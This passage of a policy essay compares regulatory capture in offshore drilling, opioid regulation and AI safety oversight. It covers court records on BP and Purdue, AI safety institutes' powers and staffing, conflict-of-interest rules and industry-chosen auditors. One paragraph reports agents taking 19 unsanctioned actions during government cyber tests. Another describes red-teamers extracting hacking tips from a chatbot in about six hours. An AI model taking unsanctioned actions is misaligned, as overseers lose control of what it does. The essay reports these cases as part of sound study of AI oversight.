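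Random assignment also has greater drawbacks when the work is complicated, because new auditors take longer to learn it. An auditor can learn to sample a textile factory's waste water in a day, while an inspector may need years to understand a reactor. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors with the same company for longer than a year in such cases, though that also gives them time to become friends with the people they audit. Random assignment also requires enough independent candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a regulator that could find only three or four qualified auditors, all with former colleagues at the companies they were to check, would benefit much less.

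## Court records: what lawsuits added where a regulator had failed

Nobody has randomly assigned lawsuits to companies, so the evidence about outside litigators comes mainly from individual cases. Court records can be richer than an inspectorate's files, because a court can make a company hand over its e-mails and its engineers testify under oath.

Two groups of cases followed failures by specialist regulators. The federal government, five states and thousands of private plaintiffs sued over the Macondo blowout. State attorneys general sued Purdue Pharma over OxyContin, a painkiller with a misleading label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

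### Six years of cases against BP

The main government cases lasted until almost six years after the blowout of April 20, 2010.

| Date | Event | Years after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2010 | The United States sues BP and other companies | 0.7 |
| November 15, 2012 | BP agrees to plead guilty | 2.6 |
| January 29, 2013 | A judge accepts the plea and sentences BP | 2.8 |
| September 4, 2014 | A second judge finds BP grossly negligent | 4.4 |
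| October 5, 2015 | BP settles with the United States and five Gulf states | 5.5 |
| April 4, 2016 | The judge approves the settlement | 6.0 |

In the criminal case, BP's exploration subsidiary pleaded guilty to 14 counts, including 11 of felony manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. It had to pay $4 billion, then the largest criminal penalty in American history, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The judge also sentenced it to five years' probation, the legal maximum.

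As part of the sentence, BP had to hire a safety monitor, an ethics monitor and an independent auditor. The safety monitor and the auditor covered its deepwater drilling in the Gulf, so the court in effect had its own inspectors for one company. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this worked. In a report under a separate agreement with the EPA, BP (2016) wrote that it was improving its processes in response to an auditor's findings and an ethics monitor's recommendations, but a company in that position would probably write this whether or not the monitoring was working.

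Probation can also end before a company has resolved its safety problems. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the company's refining subsidiary went on criminal probation. ProPublica's *Feds Let BP Off Probation Despite Pending Safety Violations* reports that the probation ended while BP was still negotiating over more than 400 other alleged violations at the refinery. The Justice Department said the company had dealt with the most serious ones.

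The main question in the civil case was how careless BP had been, because the Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence. Judge Carl Barbier heard 29 days of evidence without a jury and ruled that the spill had resulted from BP's gross negligence. His *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

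After a second trial, Barbier put the spill at about 3.2 million barrels. For a spill that size, the finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty from $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion, so the finding probably added at least $2 billion to what it paid.

The penalty was part of a $20.8 billion settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. BP also agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources and $600 million for other government claims. The five states received $4.9 billion and local governments up to $1 billion for economic losses.

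Many fishermen and businesses were paid without waiting four years for a judge to decide who was at fault, because the law made BP liable for their losses whether or not it had been careless. BP set aside $20 billion for private claims. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported that by December 11, 2010, the fund had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 claimants, or about $15,000 each on average.

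### What the companies had concealed

During the spill, BP told the government that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping. Its own engineers had much higher estimates, and government and independent scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000. In its guilty plea, BP admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents from Congress and manipulated the company's estimates.

The first civil trial also exposed a serious omission from BP's account of the accident. During the cement test, the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the well was open to the reservoir. The men on the rig attributed this to a "bladder effect", which no witness at the trial had ever heard of as a reason to pass the test. Five days after the explosion, one of BP's two supervisors explained the theory in an e-mail, and a BP vice president replied with more than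 500 question marks.

The other supervisor, Donald Vidrine, had called Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, at 8:52 on the night of the explosion. Hafle told him that a properly conducted test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. The call ended at 9:02 and neither man stopped the work, although Barbier found that the crew still had 36 minutes to close the well before gas rose past the blowout preventer.

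Hafle described the call to BP's investigators that July, but they wrote in their published report that they had found no evidence that the supervisors had consulted anyone outside their team about the abnormal pressure. Barbier called this "patently false" and inferred that BP had left out the call to avoid more blame. The court had the investigators' interview notes as well as the report, which is all a regulator that relied on companies to explain their own accidents would have had.

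### Companies convicted, individuals acquitted

Prosecutors had much less success against individuals. In 2012 they charged Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, the other supervisor, with manslaughter. Courts threw out half of the charges because the law behind them applied only to people who run and navigate ships. Prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015 after deciding the case did not amount to gross negligence, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor pollution charge and received ten months' probation (Associated Press, 2016). A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge.

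Two other prosecutions ended similarly. A jury convicted Kurt Mix, a BP engineer, of obstructing justice by deleting text messages, but a judge ordered a new trial because of alleged juror misconduct. The Daily Herald reported that Mix then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received six months' probation. A jury acquitted David Rainey, a former BP executive, of manipulating the spill estimates. Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) noted that nobody had gone to jail and that prosecutors had charged nobody in BP's onshore chain of command for the well.

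These results are hard to reconcile with the cases against the company. BP had admitted that both supervisors' negligence caused the deaths, and Barbier had found that Vidrine and Hafle acted recklessly. The standard of proof explains part of the difference, since a criminal charge must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. BP also had good reasons to plead guilty, while a person facing prison had strong reasons to fight the charges. BP's shareholders therefore bore nearly all of the punishment, and an engineer deciding whether to stop a job might conclude that he had little to fear from the courts.

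### Where the lawyers got their expertise

Lawyers who had never drilled a well won a case about drill pipe pressure by relying largely on other people's knowledge. The criminal task force included investigators from the Coast Guard, the EPA, the federal ocean agency and the Interior Department's inspector general, whose office had investigated the MMS inspectors in Lake Charles. The National Commission's staff had reconstructed the accident, and its chief counsel had published a detailed account about two years before the first civil trial.

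Alan Huffman, an expert who testified for the government at the trial, said BP's decision to drill the last 100 feet of the well with almost no margin for error in the weight of the mud was one of the most dangerous he had seen in 20 years. Barbier agreed, and concluded that the damaged rock had left debris in the well, which led to cement going into the wrong place. Huffman and BP's own drilling expert agreed that BP had broken the MMS rule on drilling margins in October 2009. This came out at the trial in 2013, but an inspectorate with access to the drilling data could in principle have caught the violation six months before the blowout.

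The lawsuits also brought out evidence because the defendants blamed one another. Halliburton's expert testified that Hafle should have stopped the work when he heard about the pressure. Transocean's expert criticized BP's supervisors but conceded that Transocean's crew should have closed the well sooner. MMS, by contrast, had usually heard from one company at a time, which wanted its plan approved.

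Barbier's conclusions differed in part from the commission's. The commission had described tests of Halliburton's cement as critical to its investigation. Barbier agreed that the cement was unstable but decided that this had not caused the blowout, because the cement was in the wrong place anyway. He also criticized Halliburton for destroying computer simulations after the accident.

Hired experts are independent of the regulator but not of whoever pays them. The government's experts estimated that about 5 million barrels had left the reservoir, while BP's estimated 3.3 million or less. Barbier settled on 4 million, close to the midpoint. The experts' fees were trivial in a case worth billions, but an attorney general investigating a near miss, with no damages to recover, would find them much harder to justify.

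### When the regulator's approval protects the company

In July 2009, MMS approved BP's spill response plan about three weeks after the company submitted it. The plan ran to more than 500 pages but had very little on how to stop a deepwater blowout. BP would try to close the blowout preventer with underwater robots, bring in experts, and drill a relief well, which could take about three months. A capping stack, an assembly of valves that fits on top of a leaking well, finally stopped the oil, but BP had to build it during the spill. The plaintiffs argued that BP could have closed the well within 24 days instead of 87 if a stack had been ready.

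Alabama, Louisiana and the private plaintiffs asked for punitive damages, partly because of this lack of preparation. Barbier rejected the request in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). He accepted that preparing a capping stack would have saved time, and that the evidence might support a finding of ordinary negligence. But he decided that BP had not been reckless, and said "a major factor" was that its plan complied with federal regulations and matched what other companies did. MMS's weak requirements in 2009 therefore helped BP avoid punitive damages in 2015.

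MMS's approval helped BP much less on the pressure test. The company argued that it had switched the test to a different pipe to follow the procedure MMS had approved. Barbier thought this hardly mattered, because the supervisors had misread the result. Some of the agency's rules even helped the government's case. They required companies to keep wells under control at all times, and Barbier found that BP, Transocean and Halliburton had all broken them.

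A court can enforce a broad duty of this kind even where the regulator never wrote a detailed rule. But if the regulator approved a specific plan, a company can argue that it did what the experts asked. American courts do not treat this as a complete defense, and Barbier acknowledged that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a safety device. Still, a captured regulator's low standards can become evidence for the defense, so litigators are not fully independent of the regulator.

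### The $75 million cap

The threat of lawsuits was also weaker before the blowout than the final bill suggests. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, an offshore operator normally owed no more than $75 million in damages for a spill. By early April 2010, BP was $60 million over budget on the Macondo well, and every extra day with the rig cost about $1 million.

Suppose an extra day of testing would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in 10,000. A company that expected to pay for the whole disaster would avoid $2 million in losses on average, twice the cost of the test. If its liability were capped at $75 million, it would avoid only $7,500 on average, and the test would look like a waste of money.

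The probability is invented, and the real cap did not limit the cost of removing the oil or the penalties under the Clean Water Act. It also did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. BP waived the cap, and Barbier's findings would have removed it anyway, but no company could have been sure of that in advance. In 2012 Barbier ruled that breaking the MMS rule on cementing could not lift the cap, and in 2014 he decided he had been wrong.

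The National Commission thought the liability cap gave companies little incentive to improve safety and urged Congress to raise it significantly. It also warned that a higher cap would not help against a company that went bankrupt before paying, which is one of Shavell's reasons for regulating in advance. Offshore operators generally had to show they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, a tiny fraction of what Macondo cost. Opponents of a higher cap argued that insurers would leave the market and small companies would have to stop drilling. Congress did not raise the cap, but the Interior Department raised it to about $134 million in 2014 to account for inflation.

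It is uncertain how much the cap influenced BP. Barbier concluded that the company took several of its risks to save time or money, which is the behavior a low cap encourages. But companies with unlimited liability also take such risks, especially if their managers think an accident is very unlikely.

### OxyContin

The FDA approved Purdue's OxyContin in December 1995. The tablets release oxycodone, an opioid, over about 12 hours. According to the label, this slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability". Purdue had no study showing that it did, and anyone who crushed a tablet could get the whole dose at once. Curtis Wright, the medical officer who led the FDA's review, left the agency and within a few years was working for Purdue.

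The sequence resembles that of the patent examiners who were generous to their future employers, but one official's career is weak evidence of a deal. Wright had also written in his review that OxyContin's only significant advantage over existing oxycodone was that patients took it less often. More troubling, federal prosecutors in Virginia wrote in a confidential 2006 memo that Purdue employees had rented a room near Wright's office and spent days helping him draft his reviews. Neither Wright nor the FDA faced charges, and no court has found that Purdue offered him a job in exchange for the label.

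West Virginia's attorney general sued Purdue in 2001 and settled three years later for $10 million. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misleading marketing and agreed to pay about $600 million. OxyContin remained very profitable. According to Financial Radars' *Purdue Pharma to Dissolve as Part of Massive Settlement*, members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018, although they said nearly half went to taxes. Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal charges in 2020.

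The states made their most important discoveries later. Attorneys general from across the country began a joint investigation in 2016, and Massachusetts sued Purdue and members of the Sackler family in 2018. Internal documents made public in that case in early 2019 described how closely family members had followed and directed sales. In a 2001 e-mail, Richard Sackler, then the company's president, urged it to blame people who abused the drug.

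The FDA had reviewed clinical data and the label, but it did not routinely read directors' e-mails. Lawyers who knew little pharmacology could easily understand those e-mails, which made this case much simpler for them than one about a misread pressure test. But states did not always share what they found. Kentucky settled with Purdue in 2015 for $24 million, and Richard Sackler's sworn testimony in that case stayed secret until 2019.

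Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The Supreme Court rejected its first settlement plan in 2024, because the plan would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. A judge approved a revised plan on November 18, 2025, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The $7.4 billion settlement took effect on May 1, 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026).

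Most of the settlement money will pay for addiction treatment and prevention. The Sacklers will pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and individual victims and their families will receive roughly $850 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* reports that Purdue has been replaced by a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose board the states appointed. HMP Global Learning Network's *Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy Plan Approved* describes a ban on lobbying and on marketing opioids, with a court-appointed monitor to check compliance.

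Few regulators could have changed a company so thoroughly, but the change came 30 years after the FDA approved OxyContin and almost 25 years after the first state sued. The FDA had removed the misleading sentence from the label and added its strongest warning in July 2001, far too late but much sooner than any of the major settlements. By 2026 fentanyl, not prescription pills, was the deadliest opioid, so restrictions on OxyContin's maker could do little for most of the people at risk.

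### Why courts rarely correct the regulator

Barbier divided all of the fault among the companies and assigned none to MMS, whose conduct was not on trial. The states' opioid suits likewise targeted companies and their owners, not the FDA. American law makes it difficult to sue a regulator for doing too little.

In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma sued the FDA after it refused their request to stop states from using drugs for executions, a purpose the agency had never approved. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The justices reasoned that an agency knows best how to use its limited staff, and that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act. They compared its decision to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

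Congress can make exceptions by specifying in a statute when an agency must act, and the justices left open the possibility of reviewing a policy so extreme that the agency has abandoned its duties. But a captured regulator rarely announces such a policy. It is more likely to overlook violations one at a time, and each of those decisions is hard to challenge. The environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to order stronger protection against terrorism at the Indian Point plant near New York City, and the agency refused. In 2004 a federal appeals court applied the *Chaney* rule and held that it could not review the refusal.

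State attorneys general cannot easily get around this. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to sue over the federal government's decision to arrest fewer people under immigration law.

Court review of regulators' decisions favors companies. If the NRC had ordered Davis-Besse to close in 2001, FirstEnergy could have challenged the order in court. When the agency dropped the order, people living near the plant had little prospect of getting a judge to reinstate it. An official who wants to avoid litigation therefore has an extra reason to be lenient.

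Outsiders have a better chance in court when an agency takes an action such as issuing a permit. But they have to know about it in time, which was hardly possible with BP's deep cement plug.

Victims also face obstacles if they seek money from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. After a fatal fire on an airliner, plaintiffs argued that the Federal Aviation Administration had checked the plane's design too lightly. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1984 because it considered the decision to check only some of a manufacturer's work a policy judgment. Four years later it allowed a suit over a polio vaccine to proceed, because the family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required.

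A regulator is therefore more vulnerable to lawsuits when it breaks a specific rule than when it uses its discretion badly. Approving BP's deep plug was a matter of judgment, so a suit over it would probably have failed. This protection is reasonable because a judge is poorly placed to decide which offshore facilities a small team of inspectors should visit, and because taxpayers, not the officials at fault, would pay the damages. But it means that litigators can punish a company for problems a regulator missed without making the regulator any more likely to notice them next time. Improving the regulator is left to Congress, the president and inspectors general.

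### Did the lawsuits prevent anything?

BP companies faced criminal penalties for two fatal explosions, and Purdue, convicted in 2007, later pleaded guilty again. These cases are weak evidence that lawsuits do not deter large companies, because only the companies that lawsuits failed to deter end up back in court. If another operator read about BP's $20.8 billion settlement, decided to repeat a doubtful pressure test and so avoided an accident, there would be no lawsuit to record it.

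Court records can reveal a telephone call that a company left out of its own report, and they can show who paid and how much, but not how many accidents the fear of paying prevented. A better test of that effect would compare similar companies facing different levels of liability, for instance before and after a large increase in the cap on damages, but Congress has never raised the cap for offshore drilling by a large amount.

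## AI safety bodies: documents and interviews on their ties to developers

The evidence about ties between AI companies and the public bodies that examine advanced AI models comes mainly from official documents, job advertisements, interviews and news reports. Courts made BP and Purdue hand over their internal e-mails, but most of these bodies can't make a developer hand over anything. The bodies are also no more than about three years old, so they have made few decisions that a researcher could check for signs of capture.

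### Who can demand access to a model

Three bodies come closest to being AI inspectorates, though only the European one has an inspectorate's legal powers.

| Body | Powers over developers | Basis for access to models | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Companies' consent | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None | Companies' consent | About $10 million in 2026 |
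| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models, require changes and seek fines | Law | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work |

The British institute's staff try to get AI models to give dangerous help, such as instructions for making anthrax, and tell the developers what they find. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

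The AI Security Institute can't order a developer to close a gap, delay a release or even submit a model. According to The Star, its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. On its website, however, the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

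CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers and has about a ninth of the British institute's annual budget.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, test general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as the earliest date for enforcement, so the office has almost no record to judge. Like MMS, the office has mixed duties, with some staff promoting the use of AI in Europe and others enforcing the rules.

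New York may soon add a smaller body, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large AI developers and publish annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law providing for it in December 2025.

Because the institute needs a company's consent to get access, the company has influence over it even if nobody at the institute has worked for the company or hopes to. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can be slower to share its next model, and the institute's managers know this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise the institute's work but note that it relies on the companies' goodwill. A developer may, though, show an unreleased model more readily to a body that can't punish it. But the cooperation that Ayres and Braithwaite describe depends on the threat of punishment, and the institute can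 threaten companies with little except publicity.

The institute has used publicity at least once. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes cyber tests in July 2026 in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 runs. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests. Its decision to disclose the incidents is some evidence against capture, because they embarrassed both developers and probably the institute too, since its own tests had gone wrong. But outsiders can't tell how it handles less dramatic findings, because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

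Britain tests AI models with developers' consent but may pass a law to compel access. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called in July for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. The AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. In October the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's approach,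 including the lack of legal powers to obtain models.

### Moves in both directions

Several of the British institute's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister. Between them, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

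The same pattern appears in recruitment at lower levels. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute promised researchers colleagues who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and possible collaboration with current teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, one of the team's two leaders, Xander Davies, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His career suggests that a public body can develop some of its own experts if it gives them good models to work on.

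Moves from government to the companies are harder to document, because departing engineers rarely make the news. The best-known American case is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI. She left the government in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the developers that had signed testing agreements with her institute. There is no public evidence that she favored the company while in office.

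The British advertisement offered between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605, and the other £70,395 is a special allowance for technical staff. The government has therefore nearly doubled normal pay for its most senior testers, yet many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. No plausible raise would close that gap. People who accept it presumably care about the work, which may make them harder to influence, but The Star reports that some call their time in government a "tour of duty", a phrase that usually implies going back afterwards to where they came from.

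### Rules on conflicts of interest

The clearest published rules apply to the British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early. The terms appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*:

- **Shares.** He sold his stakes in Anthropic and three other AI companies, and arranged to make no personal gain from a fifth, Stability AI. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards.
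- **Purchasing.** He takes no part in buying decisions that involve companies in which he has a financial interest.
- **Information.** He may not pass non-public information from the institute to his outside interests.

The pricing rule was expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that price, a $100,000 stake would have grown to more than $22 million if the company had issued no new shares. New shares would have reduced that figure, but an official who kept such a stake would still have had a strong financial interest in the company's success.

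Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of most of the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope, but this protects less against conflicts of interest than leaving the firm would have.

Engineers can have similar conflicts, since AI companies pay partly in shares. British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings to their department and need permission to take some jobs after leaving. American law bars officials from handling matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. It also permanently bars them from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they worked on, though they may still join the company. The European Commission can forbid officials from taking conflicting jobs for two years after they leave.

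These rules work only if someone recognizes a conflict. An expert told Wei and colleagues that US government reviews of conflicts are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices know little about the companies or the jobs people do there. The rules also don't address an outlook shared with developers, which an engineer keeps after selling her shares.

### What policy experts reported

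In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about how AI companies influence policy. They spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American advocacy organizations, think tanks and a foundation, and four from European think tanks. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the experts spoke anonymously.

Experts raised agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 interviews. Agenda-setting means that companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others. One researcher complained that attention to generated text and images had distracted officials from the use of AI in policing, warfare and surveillance. Experts brought up direct lobbying and similar advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. University researchers often need companies' computers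 to study large models, and may choose questions that suit those companies.

The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a major problem. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when nearly all credible experts had ties to the industry and would have accepted a job in it. Another thought that putting more technical staff in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The staff may have carried the industry's views into Congress, or they may have recognized bad proposals.

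Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes bank regulators did with banks. This is only weakly reassuring, because no American, British or EU regulator was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered most. This made the answers easier to compare, but it may have prompted them to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The counts therefore show what informed people worried about in early 2024, not how much each channel changed policy.

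As remedies, Wei and colleagues proposed spending more on technical expertise in government, improving regulators' pay and careers, and training ethics offices to understand AI companies. They also suggested watchdogs, independent reviews of rules, and non-industry funding for auditors. Disclosure rules alone would probably achieve less, because most of the experts doubted that transparency was enough to limit companies' influence.

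### What the newspapers reported

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for similar channels in news coverage. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation or public debate, then marked each one they found in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

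The paper found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Ten involved the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official still owned part of a company while in office.

The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% of the former and 5% of the latter. The Reuters figures are probably a better guide to ordinary coverage, but they may understate influence because reporters can't write about private meetings they never hear of.

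The categories also left a lot to judgment. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, choosing exactly the same labels for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which removed simple mistakes, but another pair might well have reached different answers.

Some of the 27 categories have little to do with capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most common was disregard for existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, but a company can break copyright law without influencing the officials who enforce it. Birhane and colleagues call on the public to treat capture as an emergency, though they state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

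Neither study examined decisions about the safety of a particular model. Interviews and news articles can show that an official later took a job at a company, but they cannot show that wanting the job kept her from reporting a danger.

### Auditors that the companies hire

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

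The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

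Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays the bill. The same arrangement made the factory audits in Gujarat unreliable. American companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but under two checks that a voluntary accord doesn't provide. A public board inspects the auditors, and investors can sue over false accounts.

The auditors' independence was already in doubt before the accord. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, one expert pointed out that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as the people they assess. Some evaluators have tried to address such concerns. Apollo Research, a private firm that tests AI models, sets out its conflict-of-interest and publication policies in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), where it also argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. It is right, because unpaid auditors would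 have to cut corners or rely on favors, but it also matters who pays them.

The accord could fairly easily copy the central fund and random assignment that worked in Gujarat, since all six companies need an auditor at once. It would be harder to find enough qualified auditors who have not worked for any of the six.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of these duties to be compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

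Evaluators based inside the labs could see what a visitor would miss, such as how a model behaves months before release. The NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants have the same advantage, but those at Davis-Besse still failed to recognize the corrosion, so the benefit of being on site is limited by an inspector's expertise. An evaluator who spends every day among a developer's engineers may also come to see them as colleagues. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce that risk, though developers would worry about evaluators taking their secrets to competitors.

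David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant the entry-barrier kind, which keeps out smaller competitors. In a hypothetical case where testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, they would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $2 billion to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $40 million.

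The objection that regulation creates a barrier to competitors is weaker if the rules cover only the most expensive models. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, only three experts discussed AI companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them dismissed the idea that regulation creates a barrier when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The proposed waiting period could hurt the leading companies by giving rivals two or three months to catch up, but it could also help them by making it safer for each to slow down.

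The charge of capture is premature by Carpenter and Moss's test. Amodei has tried to influence policy, but Congress has not adopted his plan, and whether the public would lose depends on details such as which models it covers. The interest of his company, Anthropic, in the outcome is still a good reason to have someone else write those details. Karpf (2026) welcomed regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026) likewise argued in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the country needs regulation but should not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

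Sacks would instead rely on the courts to discipline AI companies, through product liability rather than a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Having no inspectorate would avoid the risk of capture, but it would also leave litigators without inspection findings to draw on. Nor would his approach solve Shavell's problem of companies that can't pay for a disaster.

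Sacks's preferred policy could also be criticized as regulatory capture, since a firm hoping to avoid binding rules would want something like voluntary standards and auditors that the companies select. That doesn't prove that companies obtained the accord through improper influence, just as Amodei's support for testing doesn't prove that he wants to exclude competitors.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies might capture a central regulator, but so might groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. An AI inspectorate staffed entirely by outsiders would be no safer from those groups.

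### The case for hiring from the labs

People who have built advanced models know where the problems are likely to be. A former developer can tell whether a company ran a safety test properly, and whether "we don't have that information" is a believable answer. She is also more likely to know which documents exist and to ask for them. MMS inspectors who relied on company representatives to explain the equipment lacked this kind of expertise.

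Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left a lab three years ago may never have worked with the methods that developers use today, so an AI inspectorate needs new recruits from industry more often than a nuclear regulator does. If it can't get them, it will avoid the revolving door but will have to rely on the companies to explain their own models.

Experience in industry does not reliably make officials lenient. deHaan and colleagues found little sign of leniency among SEC lawyers who came from private firms or later joined them. People who gave up millions to join a safety institute may be unusually committed to its purpose. Some will have seen how a company ignored a warning.

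Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that even a temporary ban on later jobs can deter talented recruits. A researcher barred from AI companies for two years would return to a field that had advanced in the meantime.

### The case against

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a tester's institute examines all of them, so a tester who wants to go back to that work has to please a company her institute examines. Much of her best work is private, and if a developer quietly fixes a serious flaw she found, rival companies may never learn how good she is. Patent examiners in a similar position favored the firms that later hired them. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry during their last year in office.

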